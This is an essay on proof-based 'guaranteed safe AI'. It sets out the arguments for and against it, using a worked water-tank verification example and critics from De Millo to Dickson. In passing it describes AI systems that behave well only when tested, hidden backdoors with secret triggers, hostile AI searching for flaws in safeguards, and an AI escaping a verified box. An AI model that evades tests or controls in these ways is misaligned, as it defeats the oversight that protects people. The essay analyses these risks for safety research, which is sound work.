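# Objections to proof-based AI safety and the replies to them

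## What a safety proof is and what it depends on

Proof-based AI safety is a family of proposals under which a powerful AI system may act only where a mathematical proof shows that its actions meet a stated safety requirement. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argued that powerful AI and the infrastructure around it should carry such proofs. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) named a wider group of related approaches "guaranteed safe AI". Both papers take their method from formal verification, the branch of computer science that uses machine-checkable proofs to show that a mathematical description of a system meets a stated requirement in every case the description allows. Engineers already verify chip designs and some critical software this way. Critics doubt that the method can be extended to AI, and much of the disagreement is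 about what such a proof establishes and what it assumes.

### Tests and proofs

Testing a system means running it on some inputs and observing what happens. If a function has only finitely many inputs, trying them all amounts to a proof, but most systems worth worrying about have far too many inputs for this. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra wrote that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence, though according to the essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*, he knew that exhaustive testing was an exception.

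OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before release, but users got around its safety precautions within a day, as Dalrymple and colleagues point out. They accept that tests can support an estimate of a failure rate. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without a test driver stepping in, its failure rate is probably below one per million miles. (The usual statistical rule supports a weaker bound of about three per million miles at 95 per cent confidence.) But the estimate holds only while the roads resemble the test roads, and human drivers may start to drive more aggressively around such cars once they are used to them. Worse, an AI system that can tell a test from real use could behave well only in the test.

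A proof covers all the cases because it is based on a description of the system, which somebody has to write, instead of on samples of the system's behaviour. The specification is the mathematical statement of what the system must or must not do. The world model is the mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings. The verifier is the procedure that proves that the system, or one of its proposed actions, meets the specification relative to the world model. A verifier may also produce a proof certificate, a record of the proof that a small, simple program can check, so that nobody has to trust whoever created the certificate.

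### A tank that cannot overflow

People who verify control systems have long used a water tank as their standard example. *Collaborative Verification-Driven Engineering of Hybrid Systems* (2014) calls it classical, and *On verification and constraint generation for families of similar hybrid automata* (2025) still uses one. A very simple version is enough here.

Suppose an AI fills a tank through a valve. At each step it proposes an inflow u between 0 and 3, and a drain removes an amount d between 0 and 1 that nobody knows in advance. If the level at the start of a step is x, the level at the end is x + u − d, or 0 if that is negative. These rules are the world model. The specification is that the level never exceeds 10. A gatekeeper sits between the AI and the valve and lets a proposed action through only if the accompanying proof checks. In this case the proof for each action is a single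 sum. The gatekeeper allows u only if x + u is at most 10. Otherwise it keeps the valve shut, and u is 0 for that step.

The proof goes by induction, which means showing that the tank starts out safe and that no step can turn a safe tank into an unsafe one. Assume that the tank starts at or below 10. Now take any step that begins with x at or below 10. If the gatekeeper allows u, then x + u ≤ 10, and since the drain can only take water away, x + u − d ≤ 10 as well. If the gatekeeper refuses, no water enters, and the level ends no higher than x, which was at most 10 already. Either way the step ends at or below 10, and that is where the next one begins. So no step, however late, ends above 10. (Nor does the water pass 10 in the middle of a step, because x + u is the level it would reach if all the inflow arrived before anything drained.)

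The argument doesn't use the limit of 3 on the inflow or the limit of 1 on the drain. More importantly, it uses no facts about the AI, so it holds whether the AI is brilliant, broken or hostile. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) relies on the same fact for cars. A proof yields a condition that every decision of the controller must satisfy, and the controller itself may be a neural network whose internals nobody has examined.

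Suppose an engineer had typed 11 instead of 10 into the gatekeeper. In a workshop where the drain always removes its full 1, the tank would end every step at 10 or lower, and a million test runs would show no error. But the first time the drain was blocked, the tank could end the step at 11. Anyone who tried to write out the proof would get stuck at the line where d may be 0.

Real versions are more elaborate but work the same way. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) proves a tank safe in continuous time, where up to ε seconds may pass between decisions and the controller may choose any net flow up to (m − x)/ε, where m is the maximum level and x is the current level. With ε set to 1 and nothing draining, this rule is the one above. Trying to prove a system safe can also reveal mistakes in working code. *HyPLC* (2019) translated the control program of a water-treatment testbed into a form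 that a prover could handle, and found during verification that one tank could overflow when only a particular valve was open. The proof succeeded after the conditions on the valves were changed.

### Soundness, completeness and probability

A verifier is sound if everything it approves meets the specification in the model, and complete if it approves everything that does. The gatekeeper with 11 typed into it is unsound. With 8 instead, it would be sound but incomplete, because at level 7 it would refuse an inflow of 2, which cannot take the tank past 9. The original rule is sound and complete relative to the model, since any inflow it refuses would cause an overflow for at least one drainage amount the model permits. It can still refuse an inflow that would be safe in practice. For example, at level 9 it refuses an inflow of 2 even if the drain was about to remove 1 and leave the tank at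 exactly 10.

Soundness is the property that matters for safety. But a gatekeeper that refuses everything is sound, so the system is useful only if its gatekeeper is also reasonably complete.

A model can also be sound. If it allows everything the real system can do, and possibly more, it is a sound overapproximation, and whatever one proves of the model holds of the system. For example, if a drain always removes 0.6, a model in which it may remove any amount between 0 and 1 is a sound overapproximation. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modeling people in the same way. The model lists a set of things a person might do, rather than predicting what the person will do, and the verifier has to establish safety for each of them.

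Dalrymple and colleagues also count a proved upper limit on the chance of failure as a guarantee, and treat a proof that failure is impossible as the case where the limit is zero. Both kinds of guarantee are relative to the world model, which may be wrong. They calculate that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, behaviour that is provably safe in the model for n steps will be safe in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Over a thousand steps, this lower bound is 99.9 per cent if ε is one in a million, but about 37 per cent if ε is one in a thousand. The value of ε has to come from evidence about the world, because the proof cannot supply it.

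### Why finding a proof is hard and checking one is easy

The tank's proof took one paragraph because the specification already stated the fact to carry from step to step, that the level is at most 10. Usually somebody has to come up with that fact. Suppose water reaches the tank through a long pipe, so that water ordered in one step arrives in the next. The old rule then fails. If the level is 7 and 3 units are already in the pipe, it allows another 3, and the tank can end up at 13. To fix this, the proof must carry a different fact, that the level plus the water in the pipe is at most 10, and the gatekeeper must test that total with the new inflow included. Once someone has stated this fact, checking it is arithmetic. The specification doesn't mention pipes, though, so finding the fact takes some thought, and real programs need many such facts.

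Tegmark and Omohundro say the difficulty lies in searching for a proof. A proof is a string of symbols, and the number of candidate strings grows exponentially with length. Checking a given string is much easier. The proof language Metamath has a checker of about 300 lines of code, whose running time grows only in proportion to the length of the proof. They also note that splitting a proof in two greatly reduces the search. If there are only two possible symbols, a proof of length 40 has about a trillion candidates, while two proofs of length 20 have about two million in total. But this depends on guessing the right halfway point, which still takes invention.

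Because of this asymmetry, the party who finds the proof does not have to be trusted. Necula and Lee (1996) apply this to operating systems in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*. The kernel, the core program that controls the machine, publishes a safety policy. An untrusted source supplies a program along with a proof that the program obeys the policy, and the kernel checks the proof before running anything. Necula adds in *Proof-Carrying Code* that if someone alters the program or the proof, the check will almost always fail, and in the rare case where it succeeds, the altered program is still safe.

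The core of the case for proof-based safety is that an AI can take the place of the untrusted programmer. Dalrymple and colleagues compare a proof to a needle in a haystack, which is much harder to find than to recognise. People would need to understand the checker and the statement it checks, but they would not need to understand the AI or read its proofs.

### What the proof takes on trust

A proof's trusted base is everything that must be right for the proof to guarantee its conclusion. For the tank, this includes the checker's arithmetic, the level sensor, the valve, the starting level, and the assumption that water enters only through the valve.

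The developers of seL4, a small operating-system kernel with a machine-checked proof of correctness, have published an unusually frank list of the proof's assumptions. *What the Proofs Assume* lists the correctness of about 340 lines of hand-written assembly code on one type of processor, the correctness of about 1,200 lines of start-up code, and hardware that behaves as the model predicts. It also lists the axioms of the logic and the program that checks the proof, but the developers consider problems with these very unlikely and tell worried readers to look at the other assumptions first. The earlier paper *seL4* also assumed that the compiler, which turns source code into machine code, was correct, but an automatic tool now verifies the compiler's output on supported processors. A trusted base can shrink in this way, but some assumptions about the physical world always remain.

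The tank can go wrong in at least three ways without a single line of the proof being false.

Rain can make the tank overflow even when the gatekeeper works correctly. If the tank is full, at 10, and the gatekeeper allows no inflow, rain can still add 2. The drain removes at most 1, so the level ends between 11 and 12. The proof still holds for a tank that gains water only through the valve, but this tank has no lid, so rain gets in too. The difference between the world model and the world is the model gap. Mitsch and Platzer write that when the real system departs from the model, "all bets are off". Their remedy is to compare the system's behaviour with the model as it runs and switch to a safe fallback when the two disagree. This would come too late for the full tank, since the first sign of rain is the overflow. They also say that a fallback can guarantee safety only if there is some limit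 on how far reality departs from the model, and the system needs enough margin to absorb that departure.

Suppose that the AI proposes an inflow of 0 at every step, forever. The gatekeeper approves each proposal, the tank drains and stays empty, and the specification is still met. If the tank was meant to supply a sprinkler system, the building has no water. This is the specification gap, the difference between what the specification requires and what people want. Adding a lower limit narrows the gap. The requirement in *HyPLC* has both a lower and an upper limit, and for the tank a minimum level of 2 would do, provided it starts there or higher. The gatekeeper must then also require x + u to be at least 3, in case the drain takes a full unit, so the proof now depends on the upper limit on the drain, which the first proof didn't need. Shutting the valve is also no longer a safe response to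 a bad proposal. Even the longer specification doesn't require the water to be clean.

The last failure is in the equipment. Suppose the sensor reads 7 when the level is really 8. The AI proposes adding 3, the gatekeeper calculates a total of 10 and opens the valve, and the level can reach 11. The proof assumed that the gatekeeper uses the true level, but the one in the machine uses a sensor reading. This difference between the system described in the proof and the system that runs is called the implementation gap. If the sensor is never off by more than 1, a stricter rule that allows u only when the reading plus u is at most 9 closes the gap. The new proof then depends on that limit on the sensor's error, which someone has to establish by measurement. The boundary between this gap and the model gap depends partly on how one classifies errors, and Mitsch and Platzer list uncertain sensors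 among the ways a system can depart from its model.

There are three main kinds of objection to proof-based AI safety. The first is that nobody can produce such proofs for AI systems with billions of parameters acting in complex, messy situations. The second is that no specification captures what people value, so a system could fully satisfy its specification and still do great harm. The third is that verified systems will still fail because the world and the machine as built will differ from what the proof describes.

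## The case for requiring proofs

Most supporters of proof-based safety admit that the proofs are hard to produce. They want them anyway because they expect machines better than any human hacker to be looking for flaws. A bug that ordinary users would hit once in a million years is a serious problem if such a machine is searching for it on purpose.

### The argument from adversaries

Tegmark and Omohundro ask designers to adopt a "security mindset" and assume that some powerful AI systems will be hostile or work for hostile people. They argue that making the leading companies' models well behaved won't be enough, because other people can run their own models. When Meta gave academic researchers access to a language model, its weights leaked within a week. They also doubt that training on human feedback would make even the leading companies' models safe. They cite a theoretical result that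 a model remains open to adversarial prompts if its training makes bad behaviour rarer without eliminating it.

Slightly rearranged, their argument runs like this:

1. A sufficiently capable hostile AI will search for flaws in the systems that protect people, and will exploit what it finds.
2. Tests cover only the cases somebody tried, so passing them doesn't show that there are no flaws.
3. If no proof of a safety property exists, there is some way to violate that property.
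4. A clever adversary can fake evidence and manipulate beliefs, but it cannot prove a falsehood.
5. So only proofs can assure people that they are safe from such an adversary.

In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2023) said that "trying is not enough" against a superintelligent adversary, and that the laws of physics should make the harm impossible.

An adversary could attack anything, so the case for requiring proofs covers much more than AI programs. Tegmark and Omohundro want computer hardware that refuses to run a program unless it comes with a proof that it obeys agreed rules, and they want similar checks in drones, laboratories and chip factories. Nuclear weapons and biohazard laboratories come first on their list, followed by the chips that run advanced AI. They would let AI write the programs and the proofs, but not the proof checker.

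The point about testing is the least disputed. Dalrymple and colleagues mention an extreme case in which someone uses cryptography to hide a backdoor (bad behaviour that a secret trigger switches on) in a model. If the trigger were a random string of 128 bits, a tester who tried a billion strings a second for a century would have about one chance in 10²⁰ of finding it, and would report a failure rate of practically zero. Whoever planted the trigger could set off the bad behaviour every time. But a hostile AI that didn't know the trigger might do no better than the tester, and some flaws are too well hidden for anybody to exploit.

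### From "unproved" to "unsafe"

Tegmark and Omohundro use Gödel's completeness theorem to show that a property without a proof must fail somewhere. The theorem states that anything true in every model of a set of axioms has a proof from those axioms, so a property with no proof fails in at least one model. (A "model" here is any mathematical structure that satisfies the axioms, not a world model.)

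For a program with unlimited memory, this means less than it seems, because the structure in which the property fails may not correspond to any real run. Suppose a program searches for a contradiction in the standard axioms of set theory and opens a valve if it finds one. If the axioms are consistent, as nearly all mathematicians believe, the valve never opens, but by Gödel's incompleteness theorem nobody can prove from those axioms that it never opens.

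Tegmark and Omohundro avoid the problem by pointing out that real computers have finitely many states. In principle, one could check every state the machine can reach. Either some state violates the property, or the completed list of checks is itself a proof. Their argument is therefore right for any finite machine that has a precise description. But a device with only 1,000 bits of memory has about 10³⁰¹ possible states, too many for anyone to list. Most computer scientists expect that some safe systems have no proof short enough to be useful.

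In practice, people will know only that nobody has found a proof that a system is safe. Whether this makes the system "probably unsafe" depends on how good the provers are. Suppose that half of all candidate systems are safe, and that a sound verifier can prove the safety of 90 per cent of the safe ones. It never approves an unsafe system, so a system it fails to approve is unsafe with a probability of about 91 per cent. If the verifier could prove the safety of only 1 per cent of the safe systems, the probability would be 50.3 per cent, and the failure would be almost no evidence that the system is unsafe.

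Omohundro has since argued that a missing proof is usually a bad sign, because complex systems are very unlikely to be safe by accident. Whoever builds a safe one must have had an argument for its safety, and formalising such an argument seems to make it only about 4 to 10 times longer. If so, a missing proof suggests that the designers never had a sound argument. This is plausible for ordinary software, where people keep finding security holes in programs as basic as SSH, which logs users in to remote computers. It's less convincing for neural networks, because they are produced by training and there may never have been an argument to write down.

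Tegmark and Omohundro would reply that nobody should deploy the network. They expect powerful systems with proofs to be mostly conventional programs, which AI has either written directly or extracted from a trained network. Tegmark, in a later talk also called *Provably Safe AI*, compares this to asking an expert who has invented a way to fly a rocket to write it up as code, instead of putting him at the controls. He conjectures that the share of a network's knowledge that can be extracted grows with its intelligence. But the 2023 paper says an AI may need to be as capable as a human before it can turn all of its own knowledge into code, and by then, according to some researchers, it would be too late. The paper's alternative is to have a second AI study the first one's network from outside.

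A proof can also be missing because the model's assumptions are very cautious. The tank has no safety proof when 11 is typed into its gatekeeper, but an engineer whose drain always works might reasonably call it safe. An adversary who could reach the drain would block it, though, which is why Tegmark and Omohundro don't want to rely on what usually happens.

### Is it the only path?

The 2023 paper's title calls provably safe systems "the only path to controllable AGI", where AGI means AI with general abilities at or above the human level. Elsewhere the authors write that their approach is "likely the only way" to avoid existential risk and "may be the only guaranteed solution". These are different claims. If "guaranteed" means "proved", the last one is true almost by definition. The title's claim needs an argument that every other approach would fail. The authors mostly don't give one, and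 instead say that their opponents should explain how they guarantee success.

Tegmark and Omohundro's own proposal has trouble meeting that standard. An AI can't fake a proof, but the trusted base includes the hardware and its surroundings, and people have only evidence about those. If a clever adversary can manipulate evidence, it can manipulate this evidence too. Tegmark and Omohundro partly concede this in their list of open problems, where they ask for proof-checking hardware that is safe "against specified levels of attack" and for sensors that would give "extremely high confidence" about the state of a physical system. Their proposal would still be a real improvement, because an attacker who could once have used a mistake in any line of the program would have to attack the assumptions instead, and defenders could list and guard those.

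Some people who are just as worried about superintelligence reject the demand for proofs. On the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the answer to the page titled *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?* is "No". According to the page, proving that an artificial superintelligence will be good is probably impossible even in principle, because any proof about the real world could rest on a mistake about how the world works.

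Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that the stakes justify the cost. World output in 2023 was about $105 trillion, and they ask whether human survival is worth $1 trillion or $50 trillion. This is a good reply to critics who object only to the cost, but it doesn't answer those who think the method won't work at any price.

### Guaranteed safe AI and its three scales

Dalrymple and 16 co-authors, including Tegmark and Omohundro, made a broader proposal in 2024. They define a guaranteed safe AI system as one with a quantitative safety guarantee that comes from a world model, a specification and a verifier. The specification should state how much risk society accepts, ideally after public deliberation. The world model should cover every future effect that matters to the specification, if possible as a sound overapproximation.

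They grade each component on a scale, according to how much safety it would provide if somebody managed to build it:

| Component | Low levels | Middle levels | High levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | No model, or a trained black-box simulator | Machine-learned causal models; at level 3, human experts have audited them fully | A model proved to be a sound abstraction of physical laws; at level 5, no model, because the proof covers all possible worlds |
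| Specification (0–7) | None, or a panel of human judges | Hand-written rules for limited properties; logical rules with learned concepts inside them | Hand-written rules for comprehensive safety; at level 7, everything people might want in every context |
| Verifier (0–10) | Ad hoc or standardised tests | Automated attacks; at level 6, a search that would cover every input if it ran forever | A search with a known measure of what it has not yet covered; a sound limit on the probability of failure; at level 10, a proof short enough for people to read |

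Strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above. Red-teaming, in which people attack a model to find its weaknesses, belongs near the bottom of this scale. It can reveal real failures, but unlike a million miles of test driving, it doesn't give a failure rate, because the attacks a red team thinks of aren't a sample of what a more skilful attacker will try.

Dalrymple and colleagues do allow for better empirical methods. For example, if two detectors each miss one attack in a thousand, and their failures are independent, together they miss one in a million. But an attacker would look for an input that fools both, so the failures would no longer be independent. Since even the better methods depend on real use resembling the tests, Dalrymple and colleagues expect that more dangerous systems will need an explicit world model.

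A high grade on one scale doesn't compensate for a low one on another. The tank's safety proof is short enough to read, which puts its verifier at level 10, but the tank still overflowed when it rained. Hatfield-Dodds generalizes this objection in *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He argues that a developer who offers the three components has only moved the problem, because somebody must still show that the world model matches the world. He would prefer to spend the time asking directly what could go wrong and why. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that every safety method relies on beliefs about the world that could be false, and that a world model at least lets others examine them. That is a good reason to write the assumptions down, but writing them down doesn't make them more likely to be true.

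### Aircraft, reactors and bridges

Aircraft, nuclear power plants and medical devices have to pass strict safety certification. Dalrymple and colleagues expect that some AI systems will soon be at least as critical to safety, and argue that the standards for them should be at least as strict. Above some level of risk, they say, the developer should have to show that the system is safe. A regulator could then set a maximum yearly rate for accidents of a given size. They also cite bridges, about a quarter of which collapsed within a decade when built in the 1870s. Better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4 per cent per decade.

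This comparison supports part of what they want, because it shows that societies can demand numbers from the makers of dangerous machines and that theory can achieve what trial and error couldn't. But nobody has a machine-checked proof that a whole airliner is safe. Regulators rely on a mixture of analysis, testing and operating experience, and Dalrymple and colleagues themselves say that a safety case may use empirical arguments, theoretical ones or both. Tegmark and Omohundro's favourite comparison is with drug approval, where a company must satisfy government experts before it can sell a drug. The main evidence for approval comes from tests, in the form of clinical trials.

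The engineering examples also mostly lack an adversary. Design rules for bridges are written for engineers who want the bridge to stand. An AI that wanted the bridge to fall might be able to follow every rule and still build in a weakness. Proponents see this as a reason to ask for more than engineers provide today, while critics see it as a reason to doubt that today's engineering rules would make good specifications.

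### Certificates between rivals

Proofs might also help people cooperate when they don't trust each other. Suppose two rival governments agree that no data centre may train an AI with more than a certain amount of computation. If one government offers test results, the other has to trust whoever ran the tests or demand access to secret systems. With a proof certificate, the other government could check the proof using its own program. Tegmark and Omohundro want to use zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique that can show a statement is true without revealing anything else, so the code could stay secret.

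Dalrymple and colleagues compare this to nuclear treaties, some of which succeeded largely because each party could verify that the others weren't diverting nuclear activities to military purposes. They add that outsiders can read and dispute a written specification, which makes democratic oversight easier. They also say that once good specifications and verification tools exist, applying them to another AI system should take fairly little work, whereas a thorough set of tests has to be redone each time.

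I think the certificate argument is the part of the case that depends least on superintelligence.

A proof would be useful between ordinary rivals with ordinary software. But both governments would first have to agree on the specification and the world model, and they would need a way to check that the data centre is running the certified program.

### Three strengths of claim

People who defend proofs don't all defend the same claim, and they don't all have to answer the same objections.

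Tegmark and Omohundro regard proof as the only path to safe AI, so they have to answer nearly all of the objections. They need proofs for every powerful system, specifications that leave out nothing important, and models that hold up against an adversary. They also have to show that no other approach would work and that the whole world would adopt theirs, since a hostile AI could run on any hardware outside the scheme.

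Dalrymple and colleagues are less consistent. In their abstract they argue for "the necessity of this approach", but later they call it one part of a portfolio that also includes testing and interpretability research, and say it may not be the only route to quantitative guarantees. Nora Ammann, a co-author, has defended the portfolio view at length. She thinks guaranteed safe AI is well suited to areas that science understands well, such as electrical grids and supply chains, but poorly suited to chatbots. It is meant for AI that is too dangerous to use directly but not so capable that it could discover and exploit new physics.

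On this view, someone can specify safe voltages and loads for a power grid, for example, without having to write down all human values. Ammann still has to show that good enough models exist for enough valuable tasks, that they will be ready in time, and that the same effort wouldn't achieve more elsewhere.

Quinn Dougherty, who works on formal methods for AI security, made a still more modest claim in 2025. He argues that a proof can show that a software module matches its specification, but not that the specification suits the world. He doesn't want to prove an AI "correct", and he expects that specifications of human values would fail once a powerful optimiser looked for loopholes in them. He wants verified versions of important software, and a narrow interface through which an AI can act only by submitting code with a proof. These would be imperfect layers of defence. An escaped AI would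 find it harder to take over a hardened power grid, though he thinks a sufficiently powerful one could probably still get out of a verified box.

Dougherty therefore doesn't have to answer most of the objections about values and world models. He does have to show that AI will make proofs easy to produce, and that attackers won't bypass the verified software, for instance through the hardware. He also faces the objection that better software security, though welcome, isn't really a plan for AI safety.

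Hatfield-Dodds, who attended the workshop where the 2024 paper was drafted and declined an offer to co-author it, complains that advocates switch between these claims. They talk about closed, well-understood domains when discussing feasibility, but about the need for rigorous guarantees for current or near-future AI in general when discussing importance. He grants that different people often make the two arguments. Still, verifying a grid controller wouldn't show that anyone can verify an AI scientist, and the danger from an AI scientist isn't in itself a reason to fund work on grid controllers.

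### What "guarantee" means

*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) urges extreme scepticism about claims that formal verification will soon give strong guarantees against major AI threats. Dickson takes most advocates to be promising failure rates of effectively zero. Agustín Martinez Suñe replies that this is unfair to the 2024 paper, which lets the specification allow some probability of harm and requires the verifier only to establish an upper limit on that probability. Ammann also rejects the idea that the only choice is between complete certainty and estimates with no guarantee.

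They are right about the 2024 paper, but the 2023 paper differs. It states that an AI can't do what is provably impossible, however intelligent it is, and mentions limits on probability only in its list of open problems.

Dickson answered that only a failure rate very close to zero would be of interest against the threats people care about most. Some arithmetic supports him. Suppose a proof limits an attacker's chance of success to 1 per cent per attempt, and the attempts are independent. After 500 attempts, the attacker's chance of having succeeded could be as high as 99 per cent. With a limit of one in a billion per attempt, it would be at most about one in two million. So a guarantee against a persistent attacker can allow some chance of failure, but that chance has to be tiny, and the limit has to hold for the inputs the attacker picks, not just for typical ones.

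The 2024 definition is also looser than the word suggests, because it accepts asymptotic guarantees, under which an estimate of the risk becomes correct as computing power grows without limit. Such a guarantee may establish nothing definite about a system that somebody wants to switch on today.

Hatfield-Dodds also objects that advocates plan to monitor their systems during operation, which he considers an excellent idea but says would be pointless if they really had a guarantee. Monitoring does make sense if the guarantee is conditional on the world model, but many people who hear "guaranteed safe" won't realize that it is conditional. Dougherty, who describes proofs as one imperfect layer among several, has rebranded his newsletter on guaranteed safe AI.

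## The case against relying on proofs

The main objections to proof-based AI safety are older than the field of AI safety. In 1969 the computer scientist Tony Hoare claimed that one could in principle deduce from a program's text everything it would do, and some of his colleagues hoped that programmers would soon prove their programs correct instead of hunting for bugs. Critics attacked this hope in 1979 and 1988, and people who doubt that proofs can make AI safe still use many of the same arguments.

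### Proofs that nobody reads

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979), in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, argued that advocates of program verification had misunderstood mathematics. In their account, mathematicians believe a theorem because colleagues have restated its proof in their own words, generalised it and used it for something else, not because a formal deduction of it exists. This process exposes mistakes, but it can be slow. Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-colour conjecture stood for eleven years before Heawood found the flaw. In a later case, an American and a Japanese team announced contradictory results about the same topological object, exchanged proofs, and still couldn't find a mistake in either.

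A proof about a program gets no such attention, because it is long and dull. De Millo and colleagues imagined a programmer who feeds 300 lines of code into an automatic verifier and gets back a 20,000-line proof. Nobody will read it, so anyone who believes it takes it on faith.

This argument is much weaker today because a small proof checker can go through the 20,000 lines, and experts need to scrutinise only the checker. De Millo and colleagues also thought that nobody could verify a system large and flexible enough to do a real job. The developers of seL4 did so about thirty years later, although their kernel is small.

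The 1979 paper's argument about specifications has held up better. A program starts as somebody's informal idea of what it should do, and no proof covers the step from that idea to a formal requirement. Lipton (2019), in *A Polemical Overreach*, admitted to mixed feelings about the paper but still asked, "Who proves that the specification is correct?" People have to judge that by reading the specification, which for a real system is often about as long as the system itself. The payroll of the French national railway used more than 3,000 pay rates. A checker can confirm that the program applies all of them, but not that they are the rates the railway meant to pay.

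De Millo and colleagues added that a proof is useful only if the program and the specification come from independent sources. In practice, when the two disagree, engineers change one to fit the other. Suppose the engineer who typed 11 into the tank's gatekeeper responds to the failed proof by changing the specification to 11 as well. The proof now succeeds even though the tank still holds only 10.

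De Millo and colleagues also worried that success in verifying programs would make designers overconfident. The designers of Euclid, a programming language meant for verified programs, left out provisions for handling errors because they expected verified programs not to have any. De Millo and colleagues called this the "Titanic effect", meaning that the more firmly a designer believes a system can't fail, the worse the failure is when it comes. Dalrymple and colleagues at least avoid this mistake, since they want monitors and fallbacks as well as proofs.

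Omohundro says that the 1979 paper by De Millo and colleagues set computer science back by decades, and he blames the attitude behind it for today's insecure software. Lack of demand explains the slow progress of formal verification at least as well. According to De Millo and colleagues, nobody had yet verified a working system in 1979, so the paper had no established practice to destroy. Chip companies took up formal methods in the 1990s anyway, because they could hardly fix a bug in a chip after shipping it. Hoare wrote in 1995 that the world didn't suffer much from the problems his research was meant to solve.

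The computer scientist Leslie Lamport gives a more measured verdict in a note on his 1979 *Letter to the Editor*. He credits the paper with excellent observations and some wrong conclusions. His main complaint is that it set sensible engineers who ignored verification against a kind of verification that only naive people believed in. (There were, he admits, quite a few of these people.)

### A theorem about a model of a machine

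The philosopher James Fetzer thought De Millo and colleagues had reached the right conclusion for the wrong reasons. In *Program Verification* (1988) he argued that verifiers were using one word for both algorithms and running programs. An algorithm is a logical structure, so people can prove theorems about it. A running program is part of a chain of physical causes, which people know about only from experience and never with certainty. He concluded that verification as a general and completely reliable way to guarantee a program's performance is "not even a theoretical possibility".

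The response was furious, and Barwise (1989) reports in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* that some letter writers accused Fetzer of knowing nothing about the subject and the journal's editor of publishing something dangerous. But the more thoughtful replies conceded a good deal. Bevier, Smith and Young wrote that physical logic gates don't always behave like the Boolean functions that describe them, but that the difference is too small to matter. They argued that anyone who rejects such models has to reject physical science too. They described the aim of verification as highly accurate prediction, which is less than Hoare had promised.

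Barwise answered that verification is ordinary applied mathematics. The theorem is about a mathematical model, and it applies to the machine to the extent that the model fits it. People can establish that fit with evidence but not with a proof, and he thought that models of computers were better than most.

This seems right, and it answers most of Fetzer's argument as an objection to verifying software. If the lack of certainty were a reason not to verify programs, it would also be a reason not to calculate the load on a bridge. But Barwise's defence depends on how well the model fits, and models of computers fit well largely because engineers build logic gates to behave like Boolean functions. Nobody built the human immune system or the stock market to match a model. Guaranteed safe AI would extend proofs from computers to systems like these, where Fetzer's point is much harder to dismiss.

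### If it were practical, someone would have done it

A proof that a drone can't crash, or that a DNA synthesiser can't make smallpox, would be worth a great deal of money even if AI posed no danger. Dickson argued in August 2024 that if such proofs were remotely practical, it should be easy to name several examples. He knew of none for any engineered system operating in the physical world. Companies have spent heavily on self-driving cars, which put lives at risk every day, but still have no proof that the cars won't crash.

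The closest example Dickson found was the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a verification tool called PropCheck to show that bugs in the onboard software wouldn't make it fail. Their proofs didn't cover the descent through the atmosphere or what would happen if a transistor was defective. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and in an analysis he cites, software accounts for about a fifth of the failure risk. If verification removed that fifth completely, the failure rate would fall from about 50 per cent to about 40, which would be a welcome improvement but not a guarantee of success.

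These proportions don't carry over directly to attacks. Fixing the software doesn't make the Martian atmosphere more dangerous, but an attacker who can't get in through the software will try something else, so the share of attacks that proofs prevent could be smaller than the software's share of past failures. It could also be larger. An attacker who can reach a power station only through the internet has to get in through software, so proofs about that software might stop most attacks.

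Dickson's claim that there are no examples depends on what counts as one. *HyPLC* proved a requirement for the control program of a physical water-treatment testbed, but the proof was relative to a model of the plant, so Dickson could say that it guarantees only an approximation. But if an example must be free of assumptions about the world, there can never be one, and the lack of examples is no evidence of how hard it would be for engineers to do something useful. If proofs relative to a tested model count, there are examples, but they are small. Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* cites uses in passenger aviation and railways. She concedes that the verified systems people rely on today are simpler than the ones her approach needs and take a lot of labour to create.

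Dickson's argument is strongest on scale. Nobody has a proof for anything as complicated as the effects of an arbitrary piece of DNA on a human body. He also argues that the worst threats are too complex to model, that the initial data such models would need don't exist, that AI won't help in time, and that an outsider couldn't tell whether a proof describes the machine in front of them.

### Were proofs just too expensive?

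In an online discussion of the proposal he wrote with Tegmark, Omohundro replies that people have known how to prove programs correct since a 1949 paper by Alan Turing. They have rarely done it because it takes mathematical skill that few programmers have, but AI is now learning to write the proofs. Today's security barely keeps human attackers out, and attackers with powerful AI will be much worse. If proofs are becoming easier to produce and more necessary, their rarity in the past is weak evidence about how common they will be in the future.

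The history of software supports him. De Millo and colleagues also argued from precedent in 1979. They pointed out that nobody had verified, say, a Cobol system that printed real cheques, and doubted that there would ever be many such cases when there was not yet one. This would have been wrong as a prediction about all working software, because seL4 was eventually verified. But that took about thirty years, and Omohundro and his colleagues think they have far less time.

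The reply works less well for physical systems. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory had people who could do verification and a mission worth protecting, yet it verified only the software. The effort of writing proofs can't be the whole explanation. Perhaps the engineers thought tests were good enough for the landing, since nobody would try to sabotage it. But to prove things about the descent, they would also have needed a mathematical description of it that they trusted, and making proofs easier to write doesn't produce one. Dickson accepts that AI will probably help with proving theorems, but doubts that it will help enough with the models and specifications.

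As attackers become more capable, proofs become more valuable but also harder to get, because they must cover more. In Omohundro's example, an engineer's calculations rely on the elastic properties of steel beams. An adversary who can tamper with the manufacture of the beams can make those calculations wrong, so a proof meant to stop this adversary has to cover the steelworks too. Omohundro's reply shows that the argument from precedent isn't decisive, but not that the proofs he wants are achievable.

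### Moving the problem

Hatfield-Dodds maintained Hypothesis, a tool that about a million developers use to test programs against large numbers of randomly generated inputs. In *Formal Verification is Overrated* he distinguishes four levels, with a gap between each and the next: the properties people want, the specification of what a system does, the implementation that does it, and reality. Hypothesis skips the specification and compares the implementation directly with the properties. A proof can show that the implementation matches the specification, but someone still has to deal with the gaps between the properties and the specification and between the implementation and reality.

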